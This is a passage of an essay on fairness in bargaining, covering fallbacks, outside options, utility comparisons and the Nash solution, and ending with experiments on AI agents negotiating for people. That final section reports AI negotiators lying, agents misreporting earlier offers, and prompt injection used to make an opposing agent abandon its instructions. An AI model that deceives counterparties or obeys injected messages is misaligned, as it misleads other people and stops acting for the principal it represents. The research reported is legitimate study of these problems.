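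If effort matters to fairness, we should measure it directly instead of inferring it from fallbacks. If A earned the $36 while B was idle, A may deserve a reward for that effort, but it need not have contributed anything to the $100 that they are now dividing. Suppose B does nine-tenths of the work on a joint project and has no other way to earn a living, while A has a well-paid job to return to. A's fallback is higher, although B has done more for the project.

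Prior entitlement is the best reason for protecting a fallback. If $36 of the pot was A's own money before the two met, B has no obvious claim to it. But A's claim comes from owning the money, not from being able to refuse a deal. If a thief took the $36 and A could no longer get it back, A's fallback would drop to nothing and the thief would gain one, but the money would still belong to A.

### The argument from compliance

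A defender of actual fallbacks has another reply, which does not depend on how people got those fallbacks. People keep to terms that benefit them, as Gauthier argued, and a standard of fairness that nobody will follow is of little use. If this argument works, a person's power to refuse matters morally even when it results from luck.

But A, whose fallback is $36, would also comply with an even split, so the argument supports at most the first $36 of the $76.2 in the Nash award.

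With a fallback of $64, a self-interested A would refuse an even split, so the argument rules out $50. But it does not support the Nash award, which rises to about $87.4, because A would also comply at $64 or slightly more. At most, the argument establishes a minimum for each party.

It is doubtful that even this minimum is a matter of fairness. Suppose A has the $64 because A stole it from B. A would refuse an even split just as firmly, but nobody would call the split unfair to A. Now suppose that A earned the $64 and that a court can force A to accept $50. A can no longer refuse, but the complaint that B is taking A's earnings is as strong as before. Whether A can refuse a split therefore doesn't determine whether the split is fair.

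Societies often impose terms that some people would reject if they could. A rich taxpayer might be better off with no public services and no taxes, but governments enforce the tax anyway. The taxpayer may have a good argument against the tax, but being rich enough to do without public services isn't one.

The compliance argument is stronger as practical advice. If no one can enforce an even split and A walks away with $64, B gets nothing and the other $36 is lost. An adviser who cares about B should recommend accepting $36, or even less if A insists. B can follow that advice and still believe that $50 would have been fair. If the terms were already fair, B would have no reason to regret being unable to enforce better ones.

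### Outside options

The minimum that compliance supports is also close to what careful analysis of bargaining predicts in some cases. An outside option, which a party can take by leaving the talks, differs from what the party receives while talks are deadlocked, and it may have no effect on the final division.

Suppose A and B take turns making offers for the $100, a dollar in the next round is worth 95 cents now, and their utility is proportional to money. With no outside options, B would open by offering A about $48.70, because refusing and waiting would be worth that much to A. Now suppose A can also leave at any time and take $36. B would still make the same offer, because A would do worse by leaving, so B has no reason to believe a threat to leave unless the offer improves.

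If A's outside option is worth $64 instead, A would rather leave than accept $48.7, so B has to offer $64. B doesn't have to offer more, because waiting for another round would be worth only about $62.5 to A. An outside option therefore makes no difference until it exceeds the share that the party would get without it, and then the other side only has to match it.

The same money has a larger effect if A receives it during a deadlock, or when talks collapse against both parties' wishes. The next table assumes that the parties are equally patient and can make offers very quickly.

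| How A gets the money | Worth $36 (A / B) | Worth $64 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| As income during a deadlock, or after a collapse | $68 / $32 | $82 / $18 |
| By choosing to leave the talks | $50 / $50 | $64 / $36 |

Workers with savings or strike pay from their union can hold out longer, and every offer the employer makes has to reflect that. But an offer of a worse job elsewhere changes little, because the employer knows the worker would rather stay and keep negotiating.

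The $76.2 is a plausible prediction if A and B fear that the talks could collapse and leave A with $36. But if A can get the $36 only by deliberately walking out, two equally patient people should agree on $50 each, even with square-root utility. Someone who defends the Nash award as the result of real bargaining therefore has to explain how A would end up with the fallback, which the formula does not specify.

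Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, criticised economists for treating outside options as disagreement payoffs without considering whether anyone would use them. They tested this usual method against the outside-option principle in the laboratory, and the principle did well in comparison.

Later evidence is less favourable. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the cost of delay, the chance of a breakdown, the outside options and the order of moves. The data largely refuted the theory's predictions, and the outcomes were often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour shifted in the predicted direction, by 48 to 88 percent of the predicted amount, depending on the measure.

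### How people respond to fallbacks

If people are neutral about risk, the Nash solution and most of its rivals predict that an extra dollar in your fallback will raise your share by 50 cents, and an extra dollar in the other person's will lower it by the same amount.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs*, found that people respond only about half as much as that. They gave each person a random fallback between 5 and 45 percent of the total, told both sides what the fallbacks were, and changed the fallbacks and partners every round. In some pairs, both people made a single demand at the same time, and they got their fallbacks if the demands added up to more than the total. An extra dollar in a person's own fallback raised that person's demand by about 20 cents. Other pairs could exchange proposals freely until time ran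 out, and the effect was about 30 cents.

At those rates, A's fallback of $36 would increase A's share from $50 to about $57 or $61, rather than the predicted $68. A simple model in which people also care about the other person's payoff explains the gap, but risk aversion does not. This suggests that many subjects saw an unequal fallback as a weak reason for an unequal division.

Perhaps they thought so because the fallbacks were random. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) ran a second experiment in which 176 subjects at the University of Aberdeen earned their fallbacks. Before bargaining over £10, each subject spent five minutes converting strings of letters into numbers, and each correct string added 15 pence to their fallback. One person in each pair usually had shorter strings, but the experimenters did not explain this. In about a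 quarter of the pairs, one person earned a fallback of more than £5, so an even split would give that person less than their fallback.

| | No fallback above half | One fallback above half |
|---|---|---|
| Even splits among agreements, single demands | 54% | 5% |
| Even splits among agreements, free proposals | 42% | 8% |
| Response to fallbacks as a share of the prediction, single demands | 27% | 70% |
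| Response to fallbacks as a share of the prediction, free proposals | 67% | 82% |

Subjects often chose equal shares when both profited from them, but rarely when one would lose money. This fits the claim that a fallback acts mainly as a minimum. But the experiment is not a clean test of the outside-option principle, which predicts that fallbacks below half have no effect. Such fallbacks did have an effect here, and subjects received them when time ran out as well as when they chose to leave.

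Earning the fallback seems to have made little difference. When neither fallback exceeded half, people who earned theirs responded about as weakly as people in the 2013 experiment, who received theirs at random. The two experiments differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Anbarci and Feltovich also cite a later study by Feltovich, which varied only how people got their fallbacks and found that earning them increased the response slightly but significantly. So people may give effort some weight, but much less than they would if they saw an earned fallback as a full entitlement.

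Other experiments show that some people accept less than their fallback. In 1982, Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer had pairs bargain over money when one person could get roughly 80 percent of the total without a deal. Many still split the money equally. Bargaining face to face and having to sign a record of their agreement together may have encouraged them to do so.

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, found the same behaviour between anonymous partners. They recruited 210 people in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all students, and had them bargain by computer over 150 imaginary hens, whose eggs were worth real money. Pairs had five minutes and could send each other messages as well as offers. In one round, each hen was worth the same to both people, but one person's fallback was 90 hens and the other's was 30. An even split of 75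 each would give the stronger party 15 hens fewer than their fallback, yet about a fifth of the agreements left someone with less than their fallback.

In another round, the stronger party's hens laid twice as many eggs. The fallbacks were worth 180 and 30 units of money, and an equal division was worth 100 to each. More than half of the agreements in that round gave someone less than their fallback. Across all rounds, 85 percent of agreements gave both people at least their fallbacks. The rule that best fitted the data on average was to split equally unless that left someone with less than their fallback, and then to give that person exactly their fallback. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions fitted the data poorly.

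These results weaken the assumption that a self-interested person will always refuse an even split below their fallback. But giving up 15 hens cost the stronger party only 15 euro cents in Paris or 15 yen in Tokyo, so the results don't show that a company or a government would be as generous with millions.

The weaker parties' behaviour is harder to dismiss. In 64 percent of the pairs that failed to agree, the person with the lower fallback refused to take a smaller share than the other person, even when the offer was better than no deal. In many of the pairs that agreed on less than someone's fallback, the weaker person first proposed an equal division and then refused anything less. Navarro and Veszteg compare this to choosing a threat in Nash's 1953 model. B could likewise refuse $23.8 of the $100, but would then get nothing. If enough people in B's position would do so, the Nash award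 also has a compliance problem, and A may have to offer something closer to an even split to get a deal.

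## Second dispute: whether one person's gain can be weighed against another's

It is easy to tell whether two people have split money evenly, but much harder to tell whether they have gained the same amount of utility. Anyone who wants to add up utilities, or to help whoever has least, must make such comparisons at least roughly. The Nash solution does not require them, so an arbitrator can use it without knowing how A's gains compare with B's. But an arbitrator who follows it also can't treat B's poverty or illness as a reason to give B more.

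### The information each rule needs

Suppose A and B divide a sum of money, and A receives the fraction x. A is risk-neutral, with utility x, and B is risk-averse, with utility √(1 − x). Without a deal, both get nothing. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, calculates that the Nash solution gives A two-thirds of the money. The solution maximizes the product of the gains, x√(1 − x), and setting the derivative to zero gives x = 2(1 − x).

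The sum of utilities, x + √(1 − x), is largest when A gets 0.75. Maximin gives A about 0.618, which makes the two utilities equal.

B's preferences do not determine the zero or the unit of B's utility, so different numbers can represent the same preferences. The table shows how the choice of numbers affects A's share when each rule uses them as written.

| B's utility | Product | Sum | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
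| √(1 − x) | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.618 |
| 2√(1 − x) | 0.667 | 0 | 0.828 |
| √(1 − x) + 1 | 0.889 | 0.750 | 1 |

Doubling all of B's utility numbers makes the sum largest when A gets nothing, so adding utilities requires a common unit. It doesn't require a common zero, because adding 1 to each of B's numbers raises every total equally. Maximin requires comparable utility levels, so both changes affect which outcome it selects.

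The product needs no common unit, but it needs an agreed zero. In the last row, B has 1 unit of utility before receiving any money. Losing money then reduces B's utility by a smaller percentage, so A's share rises to eight-ninths. In a bargain, the zero is the fallback, and subtracting B's fallback utility of 1 brings A's share back to two-thirds. The Nash social welfare function needs some other zero, such as a state that is terrible for everyone.

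The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also needs a fallback but doesn't need a common unit. It gives A 0.618 in all three cases because it measures each person's gain as a fraction of the largest gain that person could get.

### Risk aversion and need

If B were also neutral about risk, the Nash solution would give each of them half. B gets only a third because of B's risk aversion. More generally, if B's utility is (1 − x)^r, B's share is

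r / (1 + r).

Here r is ½. If B were more cautious and r were ¼, B would get only a fifth.

Garrido-Merchán writes that scale independence stops the Nash solution from accounting for anyone's risk aversion. This is misleading, because B's risk aversion lowers B's share. Scale independence instead removes any information about how much the money matters to B compared with A.

B might be cautious by temperament, because B is poor and needs the first few dollars for food, or because B is ill and needs them for medicine. Any of these could lead B to make the same choices between gambles. B's utility would then be the same square root, and B would get a third whatever the reason.

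Need might instead double the value of every dollar to B. That would double B's utility, which doesn't change the Nash solution. So B gets no extra money if need makes every dollar more valuable by the same factor, and less money if it makes the first dollars especially valuable.

Need can sometimes raise B's share. Suppose B needs 60 percent of the money for an operation and any smaller amount would be useless. B is willing to gamble, and the Nash solution is a lottery that gives B the operation with a probability of about 83 percent. But a collector who wanted a painting at the same price would get the same lottery, because the formula depends on the shape of B's preferences, whatever the reasons for them.

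### What a utility diagram leaves out

Amartya Sen accepted that the Nash solution might predict a bargain but denied that this made it a good ethical standard. His example of starving workers shows that the solution ignores how well off each side is relative to the other. Suppose we could measure well-being on a common scale, and that without a contract the workers would be at 1 and their employer at 50. If we consider only the gains, a contract that raises each side by 10 treats them equally, whether the workers would otherwise be at 1 or at 50. To object that the workers are still at only 11 while the employer is at 60, we have to compare their levels of well-being, which Nash's axioms rule out.

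John Roemer made a broader criticism in *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986), rejecting bargaining theory as an approach to justice. *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* (de Clippel, 2009) credits him with first drawing attention to a hidden assumption of the theory, that a set of possible utilities contains everything relevant to a settlement.

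De Clippel illustrates the assumption with several problems, including the three below. In each, two people get nothing if they fail to agree, and they may use lotteries.

| What they divide | Their preferences | A Nash settlement |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | Both are neutral about risk | $2 each |
| Up to $16 for the first person or up to $4 for the second, with combinations such as $4 and $2 in between | The first has square-root utility, and the second is neutral about risk | $4 for the first and $2 for the second |
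| Four apples and four bananas | The first cares only about the number of fruits, and the second prefers a mixture | Two of each fruit for each person |

On suitable scales, all three problems have the same feasible set, a triangle in which the two utilities add up to at most 4. Nash's axioms therefore require a utility of 2 for each person in every case. In the first problem, the symmetry axiom is convincing because the two people are in the same position. In the second, only the diagram is symmetric, because the two people face different amounts of money and have different attitudes to risk.

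De Clippel shows that we can derive the Nash solution without assuming that only utilities matter, if we add the condition that preferences about unavailable outcomes should not affect the settlement. This is a good answer to Roemer, who doubted that any simple argument could justify the usual bargaining solutions once we describe the actual goods. It is less helpful as a defence of their fairness, because preferences about unavailable outcomes can show how much someone has at stake.

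*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) discusses an example by Pearce that makes this clear. Five children face two options. Under the first, four of them get 1,001 toys each, and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each, and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer the first option, but choosing it would be monstrous. One way to measure how little the extra toy matters to the four is to ask how they would rank it against dying themselves. De Clippel's condition would exclude their answer, because their own deaths are not among the available options.

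### Needs, tastes and beliefs

In *On Dividing Justly* (1984), Yaari and Bar-Hillel tested whether people think the reasons behind a claim matter. They asked applicants to the Hebrew University how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith. Each applicant answered one version of the question.

In the needs version, both men want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. In the tastes version, Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. In the beliefs version, the men disagree about how much of the vitamin each fruit contains, and nobody knows who is right. Their estimates are the same as the amounts in the needs version.

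| Division | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122) | Beliefs (145) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of both fruits | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| Jones gets 6 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Jones gets 8 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| Jones gets 9 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| Jones gets all 12 grapefruit, Smith all the avocados | 2% | 35% | 7% |

If both men start from nothing, the Nash solution and the sum of utilities both give Jones all the grapefruit. When the claims rested on needs, only 2 percent of people chose this division. Most gave Jones eight grapefruit, which provides each man with 800 milligrams of the vitamin. Maximin and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution recommend this division, but support for it fell to 28 percent when the claims rested on tastes. None of these rules can treat the two versions differently, because the utilities are the same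 in both.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel then changed the example so that Smith's body got only 20 milligrams from each fruit. Maximin now gives Jones only four grapefruit, so that both men get 400 milligrams, and 82 percent of 146 people chose that division. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still gives Jones eight, which only 7 percent chose. Far fewer people compensated Smith for a weak desire than for a poor metabolism. When the researchers lowered the price he was willing to pay to 20 cents, only 6 percent of 102 people compensated him, and 47 percent gave Jones all the grapefruit.

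People were less generous when Smith could get only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit. Maximin then left Jones with just two grapefruit, and support for it dropped to 38 percent among 52 people.

Calling a claim a need doesn't settle the answer either. In another version, Jones needed both fruits for his health and Smith needed only avocados. The possible combinations of benefits were the same as in the original needs version. Yet support for equal benefits fell from 82 to 37 percent, and 38 percent chose the division that gave Jones twice Smith's benefit. The researchers had left out one of the five options by mistake, but only 8 percent had chosen it before, so this can't explain most of the change. Perhaps people liked the two-to-one division because it gave both men the same number of avocados, the only fruit they both needed.

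People were more evenly split over differences in belief. Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked 62 people at lectures and seminars, most with graduate training in economics, how to divide a $1,000 inheritance between two brothers, one sure that it was worth $1,200 and the other sure that it was worth $800. Of these respondents, 52 percent gave each brother $500. The other 48 percent gave $600 to the brother with the higher estimate and $400 to the other, so that each would believe he had received half.

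The answers about the fruit come from mostly young Israelis who had five minutes for a hypothetical question at the end of an entrance exam. Economists gave similar answers, but a popular opinion about justice can still be mistaken. Even so, the survey is a serious problem for anyone who defends a formula by appealing to common intuitions about fairness, including defenders of the sum of utilities, which matched the answers about needs as poorly as the Nash solution did.

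### Bargaining axioms without a fallback

Vartiainen cites earlier results by Sen, Roger Myerson, and John Conley and his co-authors showing that no impartial social choice rule can satisfy Nash's axioms without using fallbacks.

To see why, suppose A and B are neutral about risk and have $100 to divide, and the rule may not depend on what happens if they disagree. Their positions are symmetric, so each must get $50. Now suppose a new law guarantees A at least $25. The even split is still possible, so the independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to keep it.

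But the zero of A's utility is arbitrary, so we can also count A's money from $25. A and B can then each gain up to $75, and their positions are symmetric again. They must therefore gain $37.50 each, which gives A $62.50. The rule cannot give A both $50 and $62.50.

A fallback removes the contradiction because it distinguishes two situations that looked the same. If A would still get nothing without a deal, the law has only removed some possible settlements, and A gets $50. If A would keep the $25 without a deal, A's bargaining position has improved, and A gets $62.50.

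Conley, Wilkie and McLean (1996), in *Reference functions and possibility theorems for cardinal social choice problems*, adapted three sets of bargaining axioms to social choice and proved an impossibility result for each. They then added a reference point from which to measure gains, and required a rule to be consistent only across problems with the same reference point. This let them recover close counterparts of the bargaining solutions. Somebody has to choose the reference point, though it need not be anyone's actual fallback.

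Comparing people's gains offers another solution. A judge who knows that A and B benefit equally from money has no reason to start counting A's dollars at $25, and can keep the $50 division. As *SWFLs in Economic Domains* explains, Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds if a rule can use the strength of each person's preferences but cannot compare one person with another.

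Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even under full comparability, where we can compare both levels and differences of utility between people, the available rules must ignore a range of questions about distribution.

### Tossing a coin for one item

The two traditions also conflict over how to treat chance. In the earlier example, A and B both want a ticket they can't share, and neither gets it unless they agree. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each an even chance. De Clippel points out that attitudes to risk make no difference in such cases, because a person who can only win or lose always prefers a higher chance of winning. Need makes no difference either. If the item were a drug that would save A's life but only relieve B's headache, both solutions would still give each an even chance.

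Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, uses this kind of case to show that the coin toss conflicts with expected utility theory. Let V(A) be the social value of giving the ticket to A and V(B) the value of giving it to B. The value of a fair toss is then

½V(A) + ½V(B).

An average can't be higher than both of the numbers being averaged. So if the toss is among the best options, giving the ticket directly to one of the two people must be at least as good. But the Nash solution selects the toss and neither direct award, which would be right only if the toss were better than both. Peitler and Schlag conclude that no aggregation rule whose social rankings follow expected utility theory can always agree with the Nash solution, or with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Better information about A's and B's utilities would not remove this conflict.

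Diamond, who raised this kind of case against Harsanyi, would toss the coin and reject the theory, at least for social decisions. He accepted that an individual may reasonably care only about final results, but thought that a society should also care about how it reaches them. Tossing a coin gives B a chance of getting the ticket, while handing it straight to A does not, even though A might have won the toss anyway.

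Peitler tries to explain the coin's appeal without giving up expected utility. People may value equal treatment for its own sake, but then a public toss affects their utility, so we should imagine a secret one instead. A toss can protect people from a biased arbitrator, but the theory assumes an unbiased one. An arbitrator who is indifferent between A and B may also use a coin simply to break the tie.

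This last explanation works only for exact ties. Suppose B gets a consolation prize whenever A gets the ticket, and the prize is worth 1 percent as much to B as the ticket. If the ticket is worth 1 unit to each of them, giving it to A produces a total of 1.01, and giving it to B produces 1. An arbitrator who maximises the total must give A the ticket for certain. The Nash solution barely changes, giving A a 50.5 percent chance. Many people would still want to toss a coin, because a trivial prize seems a poor reason to deny B any chance of the ticket.

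Diamond's position is awkward too, because if tossing a coin is better than giving A the ticket, an arbitrator who has just seen A win seems to have a reason to toss again. Diamond's defenders can answer that B has already had a fair chance, so the situation has changed. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the value of an outcome depend on what might have happened instead, which expected utility theory normally excludes.

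Peitler also notes that arbitrators of the American Arbitration Association decide clearly in favour of one party in over 94.5 percent of cases. This is weak evidence against flipping a coin, because arbitrators usually have to decide which side has the better claim, whereas Diamond was concerned with people whose claims are equal.

Peitler and Schlag propose an alternative that fits expected utility theory and doesn't depend on the units of anyone's utility. It sets each person's fallback at 0 and their best available outcome at 1, then picks the outcome with the highest total. In the example with x and √(1 − x), A gets three-quarters, even if we double B's utility.

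But this treats everyone's best possible gain as equally important, which is itself a comparison between people. It can also produce strange results when the options change. Suppose B would receive a quarter of the money, and a new rule then says that B may not receive more than half. B's best outcome is now worth less, so the formula scales B's utility up, and B's share rises to half.

The choice of options matters even more for the five children. If the scale includes only the two available outcomes, the extra toy counts for as much to each of the four as survival does to the fifth, and the fifth child dies. Peitler and Schlag also offer a version that measures utility across all conceivable outcomes. If these include the death of each of the other children, the toy counts for almost nothing, and the fifth child is cured. They recommend this wider version for public policy and the narrower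 one for bargaining. But someone has to decide which outcomes are conceivable, and that decision can determine the result.

### Whether comparisons are possible at all

The case against comparing people's utilities comes partly from the view that scientific statements must be testable. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who wrote in 1947 that every assumption "either places restrictions on our empirical data or is meaningless". No choice by A or B could show that A gains more than B, so on this view the claim is meaningless.

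The example of the five children makes the extreme version of Samuelson's view hard to believe. Almost everyone would say that the fifth child loses more by dying than another child loses by going without one toy. They have evidence for this, because they know what illness and pain do to people and that children are alike in many ways. This evidence doesn't give us an exact exchange rate between two people's utilities, but we don't need one to choose the cure.

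Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, develops a middle position on which comparisons are possible but imprecise. We can see how much precision matters by returning to the original example and counting each unit of B's utility as w units of A's. For w between 0 and 2, the sum is then largest when A's share is

1 − w²/4.

If we know only that w is between 0.9 and 1.1, A should get between about 70 and 80 percent, which is a useful answer and excludes the two-thirds the Nash solution gives A. But if w could be anywhere between 0.5 and 2, A's best share could be anything from 94 percent to nothing. The sum of utilities then gives very little guidance, and an arbitrator has a practical reason to use a rule that doesn't need w.

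A and B may mean different things when they both rate their happiness at 7 out of 10, so asking people directly how happy they are may not reveal w. *The comparability of subjective scales* argues that we must understand how people interpret such scales before we can assess this problem. If people's interpretations differ randomly, the differences should partly cancel out when we compare large groups, but not in a dispute between two people.

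Rawls avoided the problem by comparing what people have instead of how well their lives are going. As Fleurbaey and colleagues explain, he also had a moral reason for this. He thought a liberal society should give everyone a fair share of resources without judging their success by any particular view of the good life. Income and legal rights are easier to observe than utility, but they can leave out what matters. A healthy person and a seriously ill one with the same income and rights may have very different lives.

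The remaining defence of the Nash solution holds even if comparisons are possible. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, assumes that we can measure how much each person would pay for a share, and still defends scale independence as a principle of justice. On this view, your share should not depend on how intensely the other person wants theirs, so it would be unfair for A to get nothing just because B's desire for the money had doubled.

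Rachmilevitch also finds that an arbitrator who accepts this principle can respect some comparisons. The arbitrator might guarantee each person at least the lowest of three amounts: what they would get if the total were as large as possible, if everyone gained equally, or if everyone fell equally short of their best outcome. For two people, any continuous, scale-independent rule that always meets this guarantee must give each of them at least the lower of their Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky awards. In the example, A therefore gets between 61.8 and 66.7 percent.

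That range is narrow, but it doesn't change if B's stakes double. This is easy to accept if B has developed a taste for expensive wine, but much harder if B has fallen ill and needs the money for treatment. Most of the people who divided the grapefruit would probably give B more in the second case.

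## What happens when AI agents bargain for people

In the weighted Nash formula, a person's share depends on what both sides want, what each would have without a deal, and their bargaining weights. An AI agent bargaining for someone can affect each of these by misunderstanding what that person wants, overlooking a better offer elsewhere, or negotiating worse than the other side's agent. Most of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 concern bargaining weight and don't change what each side would have without a deal.

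### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 employees of the company, which develops the Claude models. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what prices. Agents with $100 each to spend then represented the employees on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agents wrote listings, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without asking anyone for approval. Afterwards the employees exchanged the real goods.

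Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and only one of them counted. In that version and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know about this difference. In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

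Anthropic compared the same items across the four markets and estimates that Opus agents sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and bought one for $2.45 less. Together, these estimates imply that an item would cost about $5.13 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus, which is a large difference in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, a broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

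The fallbacks were the same in both sales of the bike. Without a deal, the seller would have kept the bike and the buyer would have kept the money, whichever model did the talking. The difference was in bargaining weight. Let s be the lowest price the seller would take and b the highest price the buyer would pay. If utility is proportional to money, the weighted Nash solution sets the price at

s + p(b − s),

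where p is the seller's weight. Suppose that the seller would have taken $30 and the buyer would have paid $80. The seller's weight was then 0.16 with Haiku and 0.70 with Opus.

In a market, bargaining weight and alternatives are hard to separate, because a good agent can also find other offers. An Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and settled for $35. The Opus seller had a better outside option, because of the rival bids, as well as a better negotiator. Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates may overstate the model's effect if Opus agents found better opportunities.

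The participants didn't seem to notice any of this. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for those made by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku, a difference that chance could easily produce.

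These answers are weaker evidence than the prices. Complaints in opposite directions can produce an average near 4, and a sample of 28 is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus. But the answers fit the $100 example, where A and B would both gain from many different divisions. Someone who sells an unwanted bike for $38 is better off than before, and has no reason to suspect that another agent would have sold it for $65.

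### Where an agent's bargaining weight comes from

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, estimate something very close to a bargaining weight. They measure how much each side gains above its fallback and divide this by the two sides' total gain. When utility is proportional to money, the resulting share equals the bargaining weight. Their statistical model gives each AI model a skill score θ and predicts the first side's average share as

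1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ − θ₂)),

with adjustments for who speaks first and which role each side plays. Without those adjustments, a skill advantage of half a point is worth about 62 percent of the total gain.

The scenarios come from negotiation courses for business students, some of whom took part. When these trained students bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5, it did at least as well as they did.

Winning a large share and finding an efficient deal are different skills, so an agent can get a good share for its principal while both sides miss a better deal. In a job negotiation with several issues, pairs of students achieved on average 87 percent of the largest possible joint gain. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96 percent. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which did well against Haiku in Anthropic's market, achieved only 80 percent. That rose to 90 percent when the researchers added tools for planning and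 tracking the other side's interests.

The weight also doesn't show how an agent got its advantage. Zhu and colleagues used an AI judge to estimate how often models lied. The rate was about 40 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 34 percent for GPT-5.2, and much lower for xAI's models. A lie that raised an agent's share would raise the estimated weight just as honest skill would.

In Rubinstein's theory, bargaining weight comes from patience. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested this in 9,840 negotiations between agents. A buyer with private information about demand for a product bargained with a seller over quantity and payment. Both agents' instructions included discount factors, which set how much delay would reduce each side's payoff. These factors explained 90 percent of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced.

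The result supports the theory, but it also shows that an agent's patience can differ from its principal's. In Rubinstein's model, people are patient because they lose little by waiting. A principal can instruct an agent to bargain as if that were true, even when it isn't. In the earlier example, two players with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90 divide $100, and the first player makes the first offer and gets $69. If the second player's agent bargains with a factor of 0.99, and the other side believes it, the first player gets only about $17. If both agents use 0.99, each side gets about $50.

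The second player still loses 10 percent of the money's value in every round of delay. Liang and Xu find that the best setting depends on the role and the model. But if principals choose their agents' patience, an agent's bargaining weight no longer reflects anything real about the person it represents. Anyone who thinks patient people deserve more would have to check whether the people themselves are patient.

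How the gains are split also depends on which company makes the model. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, buyers got on average 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. A stronger model from the same company can help, as it did in Project Deal. Replacing a buyer's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini lowered the buyer's share from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. Across companies, capability predicted results poorly. Alibaba's most capable model was the weakest seller against other companies' models, keeping only 27 percent of the gains.

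A person may also get more by staying involved. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared negotiations in which one side's agent could consult a user, played by an AI model, with matching ones in which neither agent could. Across 11,200 runs, the side with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average. The gain disappeared when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", and fell to 7 percent when the user gave real answers only at the start.

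In the game of splitting $100, the side with a user earned about 26 percent more, which would turn an even split into roughly $63 and $37. Two games with several kinds of goods to trade showed no significant effect. In every game, both sides got nothing if they failed to reach a deal, so differences in fallbacks cannot explain the results. If real users have the same effect, people with time to supervise their agents will gain at the expense of people without it. Agents with a user also misbehaved toward the other side about twice as often, for example by misreporting earlier offers, but this behaviour was not associated with higher payouts.

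### How much instructions matter

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Aggressive buyers paid no less. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which agents traded books, found something similar. Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model had a larger effect than the instructions on how well an agent negotiated.

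*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so only the instructions varied. Every agent negotiated with every other, in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. Liang and Xu cite a 2026 version of the study with 182,812 negotiations and 286 participants.

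Here, agents instructed to be warm and friendly reached agreement more often but got less from each agreement, while dominant agents got more. This is the usual trade-off when talks can break down, since holding out for a larger share helps only if the two sides still reach a deal. Suppose a warm agent closes 95 percent of its deals and gains $45 each time, while a tougher one closes 75 percent and gains $55. The warm agent earns slightly more on average, about $43 compared with $41. In the tenancy and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, warm agents did earn more overall.

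The two sets of results may be compatible, because participants in the competition had five days to test and refine their final prompts, while Anthropic's employees explained what they wanted in interviews of less than ten minutes. A tested strategy may affect the outcome much more than a general request to negotiate hard. Anthropic notes some tension between its results and a 2025 experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompts and demographic characteristics did affect how well their agents performed.

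Some participants in the competition also used prompt injection, which means writing messages that trick the other agent into departing from its instructions. Existing negotiation theory doesn't cover this advantage. A bargaining weight could include it, but the resulting share would be hard to defend as fair, because the other principal never had a chance to judge the offer and the agent that accepted it was no longer acting for them.

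### What agents know about the people they represent

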